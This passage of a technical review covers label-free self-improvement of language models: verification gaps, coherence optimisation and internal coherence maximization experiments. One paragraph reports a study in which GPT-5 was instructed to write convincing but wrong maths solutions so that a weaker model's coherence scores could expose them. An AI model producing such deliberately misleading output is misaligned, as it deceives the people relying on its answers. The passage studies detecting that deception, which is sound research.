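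Which answer counts as the model's favourite also depends on the training method the researcher chooses. If all ten responses that begin with A lead to the same final answer, that answer wins a vote with 0.6 of the total, while the most probable single response gives a different answer. Training on votes would then push the model towards the first answer, and training on response probabilities would push it towards the second.

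### Checking an answer and producing one

Models can also assess their responses by reading them, and researchers often find that they recognise correct responses better than they produce them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the difference. A pretrained model wrote 128 responses to each question and scored every one, and the researchers discarded those with low scores. They defined the generation-verification gap as

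gap = accuracy of the responses kept − accuracy of all responses.

If 40% of a model's responses are right, but 55% of the kept responses are right, training on the kept responses can improve the model by about 15 points, the gap between the two percentages. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the patterns in their results matter more than the absolute scores.

On mathematics, the gap grew with pretraining compute when Song and colleagues measured it as a share of the possible improvement and let the models reason before scoring. On 3,610 trivia questions, it stayed below one point for every size of Qwen-2, Alibaba's family of models, although the largest answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model that never learned a fact cannot check it either. Voting needs no separate check, so it might still have helped on these questions, but the experiment did not test that.

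An easy check helps a model only if the model has learned to carry it out. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much easier than completing one, but on four-by-four puzzles the Qwen-2 model with 7 billion weights gained nothing from filtering its answers. Filtering raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-weight version from 9% to 26%.

Repeated rounds of training soon stopped helping. When Song and colleagues trained models on the models' own filtered answers to school mathematics problems, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds. Pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, as in the example with 100 questions. Song and colleagues suspect that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and so filtered them out.

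### Coherence across questions

If a model dates a general's last victory to 1815 and his death to 1809, at least one answer is wrong, and its other answers about the period may indicate which. A model that looks at each question alone misses this kind of evidence.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, turned the idea into a theory. They consider a whole set of answers, one for each question, and define its coherence as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the set:

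χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

Here aᵢ is the answer to question i. A language model can supply each term if the earlier questions and answers are in its prompt, or if it has just trained on them. The definition assumes that the order of the questions doesn't matter. This is true of exact probabilities but only roughly true of language models, and it is not known how large the error can be.

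Their main example asks which sauce someone uses on burgers and which on fries. These are the probabilities of each combination, leaving out a negligible term:

| | Burger: mayonnaise | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayonnaise | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

For each food on its own, mayonnaise is the least likely answer, with a probability of 0.30 compared with 0.35 for either alternative. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely combination, with a coherence of log₂ 0.30 = −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

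Qiu and colleagues define accuracy as the expected share of questions answered correctly. If people's habits follow the table, the coherent guess, mayonnaise twice, is less accurate than guessing mustard and ketchup (30% against 35%). It does better only at getting both answers right (30% against 17.5%).

Any model with accurate beliefs maximises its expected number of correct answers by giving the most probable answer to each question separately. Choosing coherent answers can improve on that only if the truth is not a typical draw from the model's distribution, or if the model's direct answers do not reflect everything its probabilities imply.

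Consistency might help a model find the truth even when the typical answer is wrong, because true answers fit together better than errors do. Suppose 40% of the texts a model learned from are by informed writers, who answer ten related questions correctly. The other 60% are by writers who have a common misconception about each question with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The misconception on any single question then has probability 0.54, so a model that gives the most common answer to each question gets all ten wrong. But the ten right answers together have probability 0.40, while the ten misconceptions together have probability 0.6 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.21, so a model that chooses the most coherent set, meaning the one with the highest joint probability, gets all ten right. The benefit requires enough related questions, since with only three the misconceptions would be more probable,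 at 0.44 to 0.40.

Finding the most coherent set is another hard search, since 100 yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers. Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard technique that repeatedly picks a question, removes its answer and samples a new one given all the others. Eventually it visits more coherent sets more often, but this can take a very long time. If the sampler starts from the ten misconceptions, coherence doesn't favour correcting just one of them. The sampler would have to get nine answers right by chance, at odds of about one in a billion, before coherence favoured correcting the tenth.

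Several existing methods are closely related to this procedure. Debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides, corresponds to Gibbs sampling with two questions, although the Gibbs version has no judge to decide who won. Internal coherence maximization optimises mutual predictability, which conditions each answer on all the others, not only the earlier ones.

### Coherence as description length

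Coherence also measures how far the model can compress a set of answers. With a standard coding method, a model that gives a set probability P can record it in about −log₂ P bits, which is its coherence with the sign flipped. A hundred yes-or-no answers that the model cannot predict at all take 100 bits. If a pattern lets the model predict each answer with 95% probability, they take about 7. Searching for coherence therefore favours answers with short descriptions, which is a kind of regularisation. The length of a description depends on the prior, the probabilities the learner starts with, and here those come from the pretrained model.

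Short descriptions limit overfitting. Suppose someone has N correct labels and finds a set of answers that takes L bits to describe. With probability at least 1 − δ, Qiu and colleagues show, the set's accuracy on all questions differs from its accuracy on the labelled ones by at most

√[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

With 1,000 labels and 95% certainty, the bound is 9 percentage points for a 5-bit description and 23 points for a 50-bit one. However, N is the number of correct labels from outside the model. The bound grows without limit as N approaches zero, so it gives no guarantee for a model with only its own labels.

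Qiu and colleagues' optimality theorem gives a lower bound on the accuracy of the answers that best balance agreement with the N labels against description length. The bound is highest when the prior has the smallest KL divergence from the distribution that produced the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest available approximation to that distribution. This is a plausible judgment about language models, but the theorem does not prove it.

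The theorem also holds only when δ, the allowed chance of failure, is extremely small, because log₂(1/δ) must be much larger than the description length. For a 50-bit set, log₂(1/δ) might be 500, which makes δ 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰. The bound then subtracts √(1,000/N) from the accuracy, where N is the number of labels. That is 100 percentage points with 1,000 labels, which leaves no guarantee, and 10 points with 100,000. With 100,000 labels, a prior closer to the truth by 50 bits raises the guaranteed accuracy by about one point.

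Qiu and colleagues caution that a method with the best lower bound can still perform worse than others in practice, particularly if the bound is loose or the typical case is unlike the worst one. They did not compare coherence with other kinds of regularisation.

For self-training without labels, they conjecture that maximising coherence under a trained prior is equivalent to balancing coherence against accuracy on the prior's training data. The pretraining text would then take the place of the N labels. Their argument requires a suitable number of unlabelled questions and relies on two approximations that they do not prove.

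### Experiments on coherence

Qiu and colleagues call their experiments preliminary. The most direct one gave a one-billion-parameter model 100 school mathematics problems at a time. In each of 40 rounds, the model saw a quarter of its current answers as examples and answered the remaining problems again. Over 100 runs, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. On 200 separate problems, it rose from about 30% to 40%.

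The average peak within a run was higher, at 45.9%, but identifying it requires the answer key. The model's developer reports 44.4% on the same benchmark with different prompts. Much of the gain may therefore have come from examples that helped the model use skills it already had, and less from coherence between the answers.

Showing the model 85% of its other answers raised accuracy by only 2.9 points, compared with 10.7 points for 25%. This fits the theory poorly, because the procedure should most resemble true Gibbs sampling when the model sees nearly all of its other answers. However, the 85% runs also replaced far fewer answers per round, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Qiu and colleagues also had to draw half of the new answers from the original prompt, because runs that relied only on current answers sometimes collapsed.

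Another experiment tested whether coherence can expose deception. GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately misleading solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems. A much weaker model, with 0.6 billion weights, gave the misleading solutions higher probabilities when it read them one at a time, but the honest solutions gained more probability from being read together. This gain, which is coherence minus the separate log-probabilities, was the measure that exposed the deception. Coherence itself includes the separate log-probabilities, which favoured the misleading solutions. The deception was artificial, since GPT-5 was following an instruction to be convincing and wrong.

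Qiu and colleagues then compared priors, using eight chatbots' answers to open-ended research questions. When the prior was a pretrained model, coherence agreed better with the chatbots' popularity ratings as the model grew larger. This trend was weaker for models trained to reason, and weakest for ordinary assistants. The result fits the theorem, which supports using pretrained priors, but popularity is a doubtful measure of truth, and eight chatbots is a small sample.

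The last experiment shows that coherence can also reward a uniform style. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an assistant model from Anthropic, answered twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones through 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The shared style made the answers easier to predict from one another but no more accurate. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the setting in which this effect was clearest.

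### Does the pretrained prior explain the gain?

Qiu and colleagues argue that the missing supervision was already in the pretrained prior. This must be at least partly right about where the information comes from, because the weights and the unlabelled inputs are the only sources available. But it leaves open why true answers should fit together better than false ones in a model that learned to predict text.

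For many factual questions, there is good reason to expect the most coherent set of answers to be true, because people who observe the same world tend to agree, while their mistakes have many unrelated causes. But this is not mathematically guaranteed. In a reversed version of the ten-question example, 40% of the texts repeat one false doctrine throughout, and the other 60% get each question right with probability 0.9, independently. Answering the questions separately now gives ten right answers, but the most coherent set is the false doctrine, which has probability 0.40 against 0.21 for the ten right answers, the same figures as before.

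In response to this kind of objection, Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining has exposed the model to too much contrary evidence for most false systems to remain coherent. They also expect stronger reasoners to notice subtler contradictions. They say success requires the true answers to have a shorter description than the average set of answers drawn from the prior, but meeting this condition is not sufficient. In the reversed example, the condition holds because the true answers take 2.3 bits and the average set takes 3.8, but the doctrine takes only 1.3 bits and is selected instead.

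Still, the explanation from the prior makes testable predictions, so it is more than a relabelling. Coherence should help where the pretraining text contains one consistent and accurate body of knowledge, and do harm where a false system is both common and consistent. The prior alone does not explain why a model leaves so much of its knowledge unused when it answers directly. Huang and colleagues' computational account explains this better, because comparing many answers is a search that the model does not carry out when it answers a single question.

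### A firmer guarantee for a narrower kind of coherence

Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, use the word "coherent" for a model that gives the same distribution of answers to equivalent inputs, such as a question and its paraphrase. Their method replaces a model with the closest coherent one. If the ideal model is itself coherent, then

distance(ideal, new) ≤ distance(ideal, old) − distance(new, old).

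The new model is therefore closer to the ideal than the old one was, unless the old one was already coherent. Closeness can be measured by squared distance, KL divergence or any other member of a large family of measures. The proof, which generalises Pythagoras's theorem, assumes that a mixture of any two permitted models is also permitted. This is generally not true of neural networks of a fixed size.

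Suppose a model gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question with probability 0.9 and to its paraphrase with probability 0.3. With squared distance and equal weights, the closest coherent model gives the right answer with probability 0.6 for both wordings. The average squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.16, and the model now favours the right answer for both wordings.

But moving closer to the ideal doesn't always produce more right answers. If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the coherent model gives 0.4 to both. The average squared error still falls, from 0.40 to 0.36, but the model used to favour the right answer to one version and now favours the wrong answer to both.

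Unlike Qiu and colleagues' theorem, this guarantee requires neither correct labels nor a prior close to the truth. But someone must supply outside information about which inputs are equivalent. The method also can only reduce errors that vary between equivalent inputs. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question is already coherent, so the method leaves it unchanged.

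## Experiments: fine-tuning on labels the model chose for itself

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) is the best-known experimental attempt to have a pretrained model label its own training data, and one of the methods that Qiu and colleagues relate to their theory. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, introduced it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025, revised January 2026). Given a set of unlabelled claims, ICM searches for the labels that fit together best according to the model. The researchers then fine-tune the model on those labels or put them in a few-shot prompt, and test how accurately it labels new claims.

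### How the algorithm scores labels

Each example pairs an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, such as "True" or "False". Mutual predictability measures how well the model can infer each label in a set D from all the others:

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other examples in D with their labels).

To compute one term, the algorithm puts the other labelled examples in a few-shot prompt and reads off the probability of yᵢ. The sum is high when the labels follow a single concept that the model can pick up from examples. The full score subtracts contradictions:

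U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

Here I(D) counts pairs of labels that break a rule, and α, normally 50, sets the relative weight of the two terms. For mathematics problems and factual questions, the rule was that two different answers to the same question cannot both be true. For comparisons, it was that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true.

Without a rule, a useless set of labels can get the highest score. Suppose the data contain four comparisons, each stated in both orders, which makes eight claims. The table uses invented probabilities and α = 50.

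| Labels | Probability of each label given the others | α · P(D) | I(D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow helpfulness | 0.90 | −42 | 0 | −42 |
| Random but consistent | 0.50 | −277 | 0 | −277 |
| "True" for every claim | 0.99 | −4 | 8 | −12 |

Eight identical labels are very easy to predict from one another, so they get the best score even though they break the rule for all four comparisons (the formula counts each broken pair twice). Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score left many contradictions in practice, so their algorithm also repairs them directly.

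### The search

ICM starts by giving random labels to eight examples. When every example started with a random or zero-shot label, the search often got stuck on a poor set of labels. With no initial labels, the model had too little context to infer the task.

The algorithm then picks one example at a time, usually an unlabelled one but sometimes one it has labelled before, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples. If this contradicts an existing label, ICM tries every consistent combination of labels for the two examples and keeps the one with the highest score. ICM makes this repair before deciding whether to accept the change, so a correct new label can overturn an older wrong one.

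ICM accepts any change that raises the score. If a change lowers the score, ICM accepts it with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in score and T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and slowly drops. A change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of acceptance at the first step but only a 2% chance at the thousandth. This rule, adapted from a standard method called simulated annealing, lets the search escape bad labels early on and settle later.

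The search averaged 2.0 to 3.9 steps per example, depending on the dataset. But each step recalculates the predictability of all the labels so far, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of examples, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues note in a follow-up, *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. Long inputs are also a problem, because many examples have to fit into one prompt.

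### Results on public benchmarks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on pretrained Llama 3 models from Meta. For GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the models had to judge whether a solution written by a language model was correct. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they had to judge proposed answers. For Alpaca, a set of user requests with two responses each, they had to judge which response was more helpful and harmless.

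| Task | Model weights | Training examples | Test examples | Zero-shot accuracy | Accuracy with ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 billion | 2,560 | 2,971 | 48% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 70 billion | 2,560 | 1,000 | 60% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 70 billion | 2,048 | 933 | 50% | 68.0% |

ICM's labels worked about as well as golden labels on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and better than labels from human annotators on Alpaca. ICM's labels also consistently beat labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. An older unsupervised method, contrast-consistent search, searches inside the network for a direction along which a claim and its negation get opposite scores. It reached only 67%, 63% and 53% on the three tasks, even though Wen and colleagues reported its best result across all the network's layers.

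The human labels are a fairly weak baseline in the Alpaca comparison. Each training example was labelled by one annotator, whose choice is a noisy guide to the majority view of four annotators used in the test. The zero-shot scores may also be slightly too low, because the prompts ended in a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number. Shrivastava and colleagues improved zero-shot accuracy a little by removing the space.

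Supervision can also achieve more than it does with golden labels from a few thousand examples. GSM8K and Alpaca have over ten times as many labelled training examples as Wen and colleagues used, and Shrivastava and colleagues gained about 10 points by fine-tuning on the larger sets. They did not test whether ICM would improve similarly with more unlabelled examples.

### A task that people do badly

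Human labels are least useful when people cannot do the task, so Wen and colleagues chose a task that language models do much better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the task was to pick the one more likely to be the man's. The golden labels came from the bloggers' own statements about their gender. Five annotators, all native speakers hired online, were right on 60% of 100 test pairs and 53.8% of 48 training pairs. ICM reached about 80%, the same as golden labels.

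The annotators' labels were also perfectly consistent, in that reversing the order of a pair never changed their judgment of it. Labels can therefore satisfy the consistency rule completely and still be little better than guessing.

The result is good evidence that the model's skill on this task did not come from imitating annotators. How much ICM added is less certain. Wen and colleagues reported zero-shot accuracy of about 65%, but Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75%, compared with 78% using golden labels, and could not fully explain the discrepancy. By Shrivastava and colleagues' figures, the model showed most of the skill when asked directly, and any method could add only three points before matching the golden labels.

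### An assistant trained without human preference labels

Wen and colleagues then tried the method at a scale closer to commercial training. They had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, label 5,000 pairs of responses by whether the claim "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B" was true, and fine-tuned it on those labels to make a reward model. They trained a second reward model for comparison, using high-quality human labels of the kind Anthropic uses for its products. They used each reward model to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning.

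The two assistants earned similar scores on average. The one trained without human preference labels learned faster and did better on chat and safety, but worse on mathematics and code, where correctness is easiest to define. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, the one for Claude 4 Opus. If that model was trained on human preferences, as production reward models usually are, there is no obvious reason it would favour the unsupervised assistant. But it may share biases with the other two reward models, such as towards a certain tone, and agreement between related models is weak evidence that an answer is good.

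On RewardBench, a public test that uses pairs of responses where the better one is known, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human labels scored higher on average than the unsupervised one. Most of the reward models were close to guessing on two difficult parts of the test, but the model trained on human labels reached 66%. It evidently learned something from them that the unsupervised search did not bring out. When trained on only 512 human labels, however, the reward model did 6% worse than the one trained on 5,000 unsupervised labels.

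The first version of the paper, from June 2025, reported a clearer advantage for unsupervised training with smaller models. The unsupervised reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, against 72.2% for the one trained on human labels, and the assistant trained with it won 60% of direct comparisons. The later tests suggest that the advantage shrinks as models improve. Unsupervised reward models trained on 5,000 pairs rose from 69% with Claude 3.5 Haiku to 79% with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, but those trained on human labels improved more, going from slightly behind to ahead. Wen and colleagues expect unsupervised training to lead again once models far surpass people at the tasks, but these data are not enough to tell whether they are right.

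The Claude 4 Sonnet experiment also used a different algorithm, because production examples are too long to fit many into one prompt. The algorithm starts with the model's own label for every example and resolves each contradiction in favour of the most confident label. It then divides the data into parts. For each part, it trains a copy of the model on the others and uses that copy to relabel the part left out. Next, it trains the model on the combined labels and repeats the process.

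This is much closer to ordinary pseudo-labelling, except that no copy relabels examples it has just trained on. It has no step for accepting or rejecting a label by score, and it starts from a full set of the model's own labels, a starting point that often led to poor results in the original search. The assistant's success therefore supports the general idea of training on mutually predictable labels more than it supports the search tested on the public benchmarks.

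### What the controls rule out

ICM's results were so close to those from golden labels that the researchers first suspected a mistake. They repeated the experiment on several datasets, reran the algorithm on a copy of the data with the labels deleted, and had one co-author replicate the findings on another model with separate code. These checks make it unlikely that the algorithm had used the golden labels.

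Wen and colleagues also tested whether any moderately accurate set of labels would have been enough because the models could tolerate wrong ones. They made sets of labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had random errors, and put both kinds in few-shot prompts. ICM's labels gave substantially better results every time.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, repeated this control on survey questions, where the golden label is the answer most common in a given country or political group. (Feng also worked on the original paper.) They altered ICM's labels at random while keeping the labels' accuracy within half a percentage point of the original. On two survey datasets, using the altered labels lowered test accuracy by about eight points. On one of the two, GlobalOpinionQA, the altered labels were no more useful than a zero-shot prompt,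 while accuracy was 71.7% with ICM's labels and 71.2% with golden labels.

This result can be reconciled with the theory of neighbours, in which scattered errors are the easy ones to correct. A model reading a prompt averages over neighbours, but it also has to work out which concept the labels express. Random errors obscure that concept, while systematic errors can look like a slightly different one. Wen and colleagues give a similar explanation, that their labels match the model's own understanding of the task.

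If that is right, the control shows that the labels are easy for the model to learn from, but not that they are true. Labels that followed a familiar but mistaken concept would have the same advantage over randomly corrupted ones. Also, both teams ran the control with prompts, so it is not direct evidence about fine-tuning.

The eight starting labels might have been correct by luck, so Wen and colleagues also tested other starting labels on TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-weight model. Random labels did about as well on average as golden ones but varied slightly more between runs. Eight wrong labels lowered accuracy moderately, but the search recovered from most of the damage. Yarowsky's algorithm, by contrast, had depended heavily on its seed words.

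The recovery from wrong labels also suggests where the class names come from. The structure of the inputs does not supply them, so eight reversed labels should push the search towards reversing the names. This mostly did not happen, probably because the prompt contained the words "True" and "False", whose meanings the model had learned in pretraining.

Without the consistency rule, the search on Alpaca nearly always ended with the same label for every example. On TruthfulQA, this seldom happened and accuracy fell only moderately. Mutual predictability is therefore not enough on some tasks, which also need a consistency rule supplied by a person.

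For TruthfulQA, the rule also contained more information than its description suggests. Shrivastava and colleagues report that the implementation counted two answers as consistent only if they got the same label when their golden labels matched and different labels when their golden labels differed. Suppose a question has five proposed answers, all false. Labelling them consistently then means giving all five the same label, so one absurd answer is enough to identify the other four as false. This information would still have leaked if the labels had been deleted from the data file but the groupings kept. Since accuracy fell only moderately without the rule, the leak probably accounts for a minor part of the gain, but the TruthfulQA result was not fully unsupervised.

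### Could the models have memorised the answers?

Pretraining data can include the benchmarks that researchers later use as tests, which is called contamination. Wen and colleagues could not check for contamination because they had no access to Llama's pretraining text. They argue that it isn't a serious concern, partly because zero-shot accuracy was close to guessing and partly because they had turned GSM8K and TruthfulQA into true-or-false tasks that differ from the originals.

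Low zero-shot accuracy is poor evidence that a model hasn't memorised the answers. ICM assumes that direct questions can fail to elicit what a model has learned, and they could also fail to elicit memorised answers.

Contamination is less of a concern for GSM8K, according to Meta's own figures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counts 41% of the test problems as contaminated, but estimates that this raised the 8-billion-weight model's score by 0.0 points and the 70-billion-weight model's by 0.1. These estimates are for solving problems, and memory could conceivably help more with judging a finished solution. However, language models had newly written the solutions in Wen and colleagues' task, so the model had to evaluate reasoning it was very unlikely to have seen.

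TruthfulQA's labels are more likely to have appeared in pretraining data, because the benchmark has been public since 2021 and its original form lists true and false answers. This concern applies least to the assistant experiment, because its training pairs were not in Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining data.

### How much people contributed

ICM uses no human labels for individual examples, but people chose a dataset in which every example poses the same kind of question. They also wrote the consistency rule and the sentence that each label completes. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives limited control over how the resulting model behaves, so it still needs human input such as a task description.

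These contributions are too small to contain the answers. Choosing one concept from a thousand takes about 10 bits of information, while 2,560 true-or-false labels can hold up to 2,560 bits. The words "helpful and harmless" do not determine which of two particular responses is better. Except where TruthfulQA's rule leaked label information, the information about which examples were true had to come from the model's weights and the unlabelled inputs.

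The gain probably came more from the model's weights than from the inputs or the wording of the task. On TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than golden labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but matched them with the 70-billion-parameter one. Among the six models that Mahbub and colleagues tested, the weakest, OLMo-3-7B, did worse with ICM's labels than with a zero-shot prompt on three of four datasets. That result would be harder to explain if the gain came mainly from patterns in the inputs or from the task's wording, because those were the same for the stronger models.

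But ten bits can determine which concept the labels follow. ICM did no better than chance when the criterion, left out of the task description, was whether a poem mentioned the sun. Naming the concept is not always enough, because *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that most unsupervised elicitation methods follow the most salient feature even when the prompt names another. In a comment on the online announcement of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a reader who had replicated the work credited much of its success to the consistency rule and to task names such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness".

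TruthfulQA should have been the most informative benchmark about concepts, because the true answers to its questions differ from what many people believe. High accuracy there suggests that the word "True" led the model to label by fact rather than popularity, but TruthfulQA also has the leak and the greatest risk of contamination. GSM8K and the blog posts are cleaner evidence of latent knowledge, although neither involves a widespread false belief that competes with the right answer.

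The evidence that mutual predictability causes the gain is weaker than the evidence for latent knowledge. The equal-accuracy control compares ICM's labels with damaged ones, but not with labels the same model could produce by a simpler method. Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results on Alpaca or the blog posts, but they came close to its published accuracy on several tasks with much simpler methods.

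## What the overall distribution of labels contributes

Facts about a whole set of labels can be useful even when nobody knows whether any particular claim is true. These facts include the format of the answers, the share of each label (the label balance) and rules that link labels, such as ICM's rule that two different answers to the same question cannot both be true.

This kind of knowledge often provides little information. A hundred true-or-false claims can be labelled in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, which is 100 bits of uncertainty. Learning that exactly half of the claims are true removes less than four of those bits, yet four bits can raise accuracy by 30 points. A rule can remove more of the uncertainty. For example, if at most one of four different answers to a mathematics problem can be true, the number of possible labellings falls from 16 to five.

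### Setting the threshold

Suppose a model scores each of 100 claims, half of them true, by the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False", and answers "True" if the score is above zero. The model usually gives true claims higher scores, but it also gives the word "True" extra probability whatever the claim, so all 100 scores are above zero. It therefore answers "True" to every claim and is right 50% of the time.

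Someone who knows that half of the 100 claims are true can move the threshold to the median score and call only the 50 highest-scoring claims true. If 40 of these are true, the lower half contains the other 10 true claims and 40 false ones, so accuracy rises to 80%. The label balance only sets the threshold, and the information about individual claims was already in the model's ranking.

The same cut does badly when the assumed balance is wrong. If only 10 of the claims are true, a cut at the median still calls 50 of them true, and at least 40 of those labels are wrong. Accuracy cannot exceed 60% even if the ranking is perfect, whereas calling every claim false would score 90%. In general,

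accuracy ≤ 1 − |share of claims that are true − share labelled true|.

*They Can See It but Not Say It* (2026) reports a model's results on a visual test where 70% of the questions had one answer and 30% had the other. Before self-training, the model gave the common answer 99.3% of the time and was 69.8% accurate. After self-training, it split its answers 52 to 48 and its accuracy fell to 55.5%. But its ranking improved, as the chance that it scored a random example of one class above a random example of the other rose from 50.1% to 57.0%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, also rose, from 50.1% to 55.6%. Whether the model got better depends on whether its users care more about overall accuracy or about recognising the rarer class.

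In practice the label balance is often unknown. Canavan and colleagues give the example of searching for malicious code, where most of the available samples are probably harmless. They suggest estimating the balance with a weak classifier, such as the model's own zero-shot answers. But the model in the example above would estimate that all 100 claims are true.

A rule can sometimes make the balance of labels unnecessary. Suppose a model gives "A is better than B" a score of 3 and "B is better than A" a score of 2. With a threshold of zero, it labels both true. Under the rule that exactly one must be true, the obvious choice is the statement with the higher score, and any general preference for the word "True" cancels out. The rule reveals the model's existing preference without adding information about whether A is better than B.

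### Few-shot examples with random labels

The best-known evidence that format matters more than individual labels comes from few-shot prompting. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave language models 16 labelled examples before each question, then replaced the labels with random ones. They tested six models, from GPT-2 Large to GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets, using two methods of reading off each model's answer. Models scored only 0 to 5 points lower with random labels than with correct ones, and still did much better than with no examples.

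The team then varied other parts of the prompt. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input. Listing inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, was about as bad as giving no examples, or worse. Random labels did less harm when the team drew them in the dataset's true proportions instead of in equal shares.

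Min and colleagues concluded that the models had learned the link between inputs and labels in pretraining, and that the examples in the prompt mostly showed them which task to do. A zero-shot prompt is therefore a weak baseline for self-training, because anyone with unlabelled inputs can attach random labels to them and get much of the benefit of a few-shot prompt.

Later work found that the labels matter more than the averages suggested. The original paper already mentions a loss of nearly 14 points for one model on a dataset of financial news. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) found that the effect of correct labels varies with the experimental setup, particularly the prompt's wording and the model's size, and that reversing the labels substantially harms classification. Random labels on a two-way task are right half the time and express no particular concept, so a model can fall back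 on what it learned in pretraining, while reversed labels consistently express the opposite concept.

In *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023), random labels significantly lowered performance on almost every dataset when the prompt contained the examples most similar to the question. This is likely because a similar example's label influences a model more than an unrelated text's label does. The control experiments on ICM are consistent with this finding, since randomly placed errors also made its labels less useful.

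### Taking ICM apart

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested how much of ICM's success comes from simpler ingredients. They built several methods from four components, omitting the explicit search for mutual predictability.

The simplest component was a few-shot prompt in which a random half of the examples were labelled "True" and the rest "False". Another was enforced consistency. For GSM8K, for instance, the method found the solution the model scored highest for each problem. If that score was above zero, the method labelled that solution and any others with the same final answer true, and the rest false.

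In bootstrapping, the model's predictions from one round became the few-shot examples for the next. Its zero-shot predictions went into prompts with eight examples, and its predictions from those prompts went into prompts with up to 128. Every prompt contained equal numbers of "True" and "False" predictions, so the procedure assumed a balanced dataset. A variant called confidence selection kept only the 64 most confident predictions of each label out of 512 examples.

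The table shows what each component did on the four datasets from the original study.

| Dataset | Random labels | Enforced consistency | Bootstrapping | Confidence selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | One example came within 1 point of golden labels | Almost matched golden labels in fine-tuning | Little left to gain | Little difference |
| GSM8K | About 10 points above zero-shot | Almost matched golden labels in fine-tuning | Needed two rounds to help much | Little difference |
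| TruthfulQA | About 13 points above zero-shot | Not enough alone | Closer to golden labels each round | Helped in the first round |
| Blog posts | Worse than zero-shot | Matched golden labels when combined with bootstrapping | One round matched golden labels | Matched golden labels |

The blog-post results come from prompting only. For the other three datasets, the researchers also fine-tuned the models. They had each model label 512 examples, trained it on those labels, had the updated model label the next 512, and continued for three passes through the data.

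They summarised the results as the share of a gap that each method recovered:

share recovered = (method − zero-shot) / (golden labels − zero-shot).

On GSM8K, for example, four examples with random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points to 61%, and sixteen with golden labels raised it to 68%. Random labels therefore recovered about 59% of the gap between the starting accuracy and the accuracy with golden labels (10 of 17 points). Across the three main datasets, with about 2,000 training examples, prompting with random labels recovered 53–93% of the gap, and fine-tuning on predictions from those prompts recovered 62–96%. Bootstrapping with enforced consistency recovered 83–100% in prompting and 91–99% in fine-tuning.

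Random labels carry no information about which claims are true, so this part of the gain must come from the format, the label balance and the example inputs. The experiment does not separate their effects. Drawing each label independently gave similar results, but those labels were still half "True" on average. Random labels that were 90% "True" would be a better test of how much the balance matters.

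The Alpaca results closely resemble the threshold example. Wen and colleagues measured zero-shot accuracy of 50% on Alpaca, which is exactly what a model scores if it gives the same label to both orderings of every pair. One randomly labelled example, or a rule that the two orderings must get opposite labels, removed most of the deficit, so the model could evidently tell which response was better before it was trained to label them.

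This explanation also fits the exception, the blog posts, where the zero-shot prompt already did almost as well as golden labels. The model did not need help with the format, so random labels probably added only noise.

Bootstrapping provides more than format and label balance, because the predictions it feeds back contain what the model knows about individual examples. It may also increase mutual predictability indirectly, since the model uses earlier labels to choose each new one. The study therefore shows that ICM's explicit search is mostly unnecessary on these datasets, but not that mutual predictability is irrelevant. In a comment on the announcement by Wen and colleagues, a mentor of the follow-up project reported becoming more sceptical that mutual predictability explained the gains.

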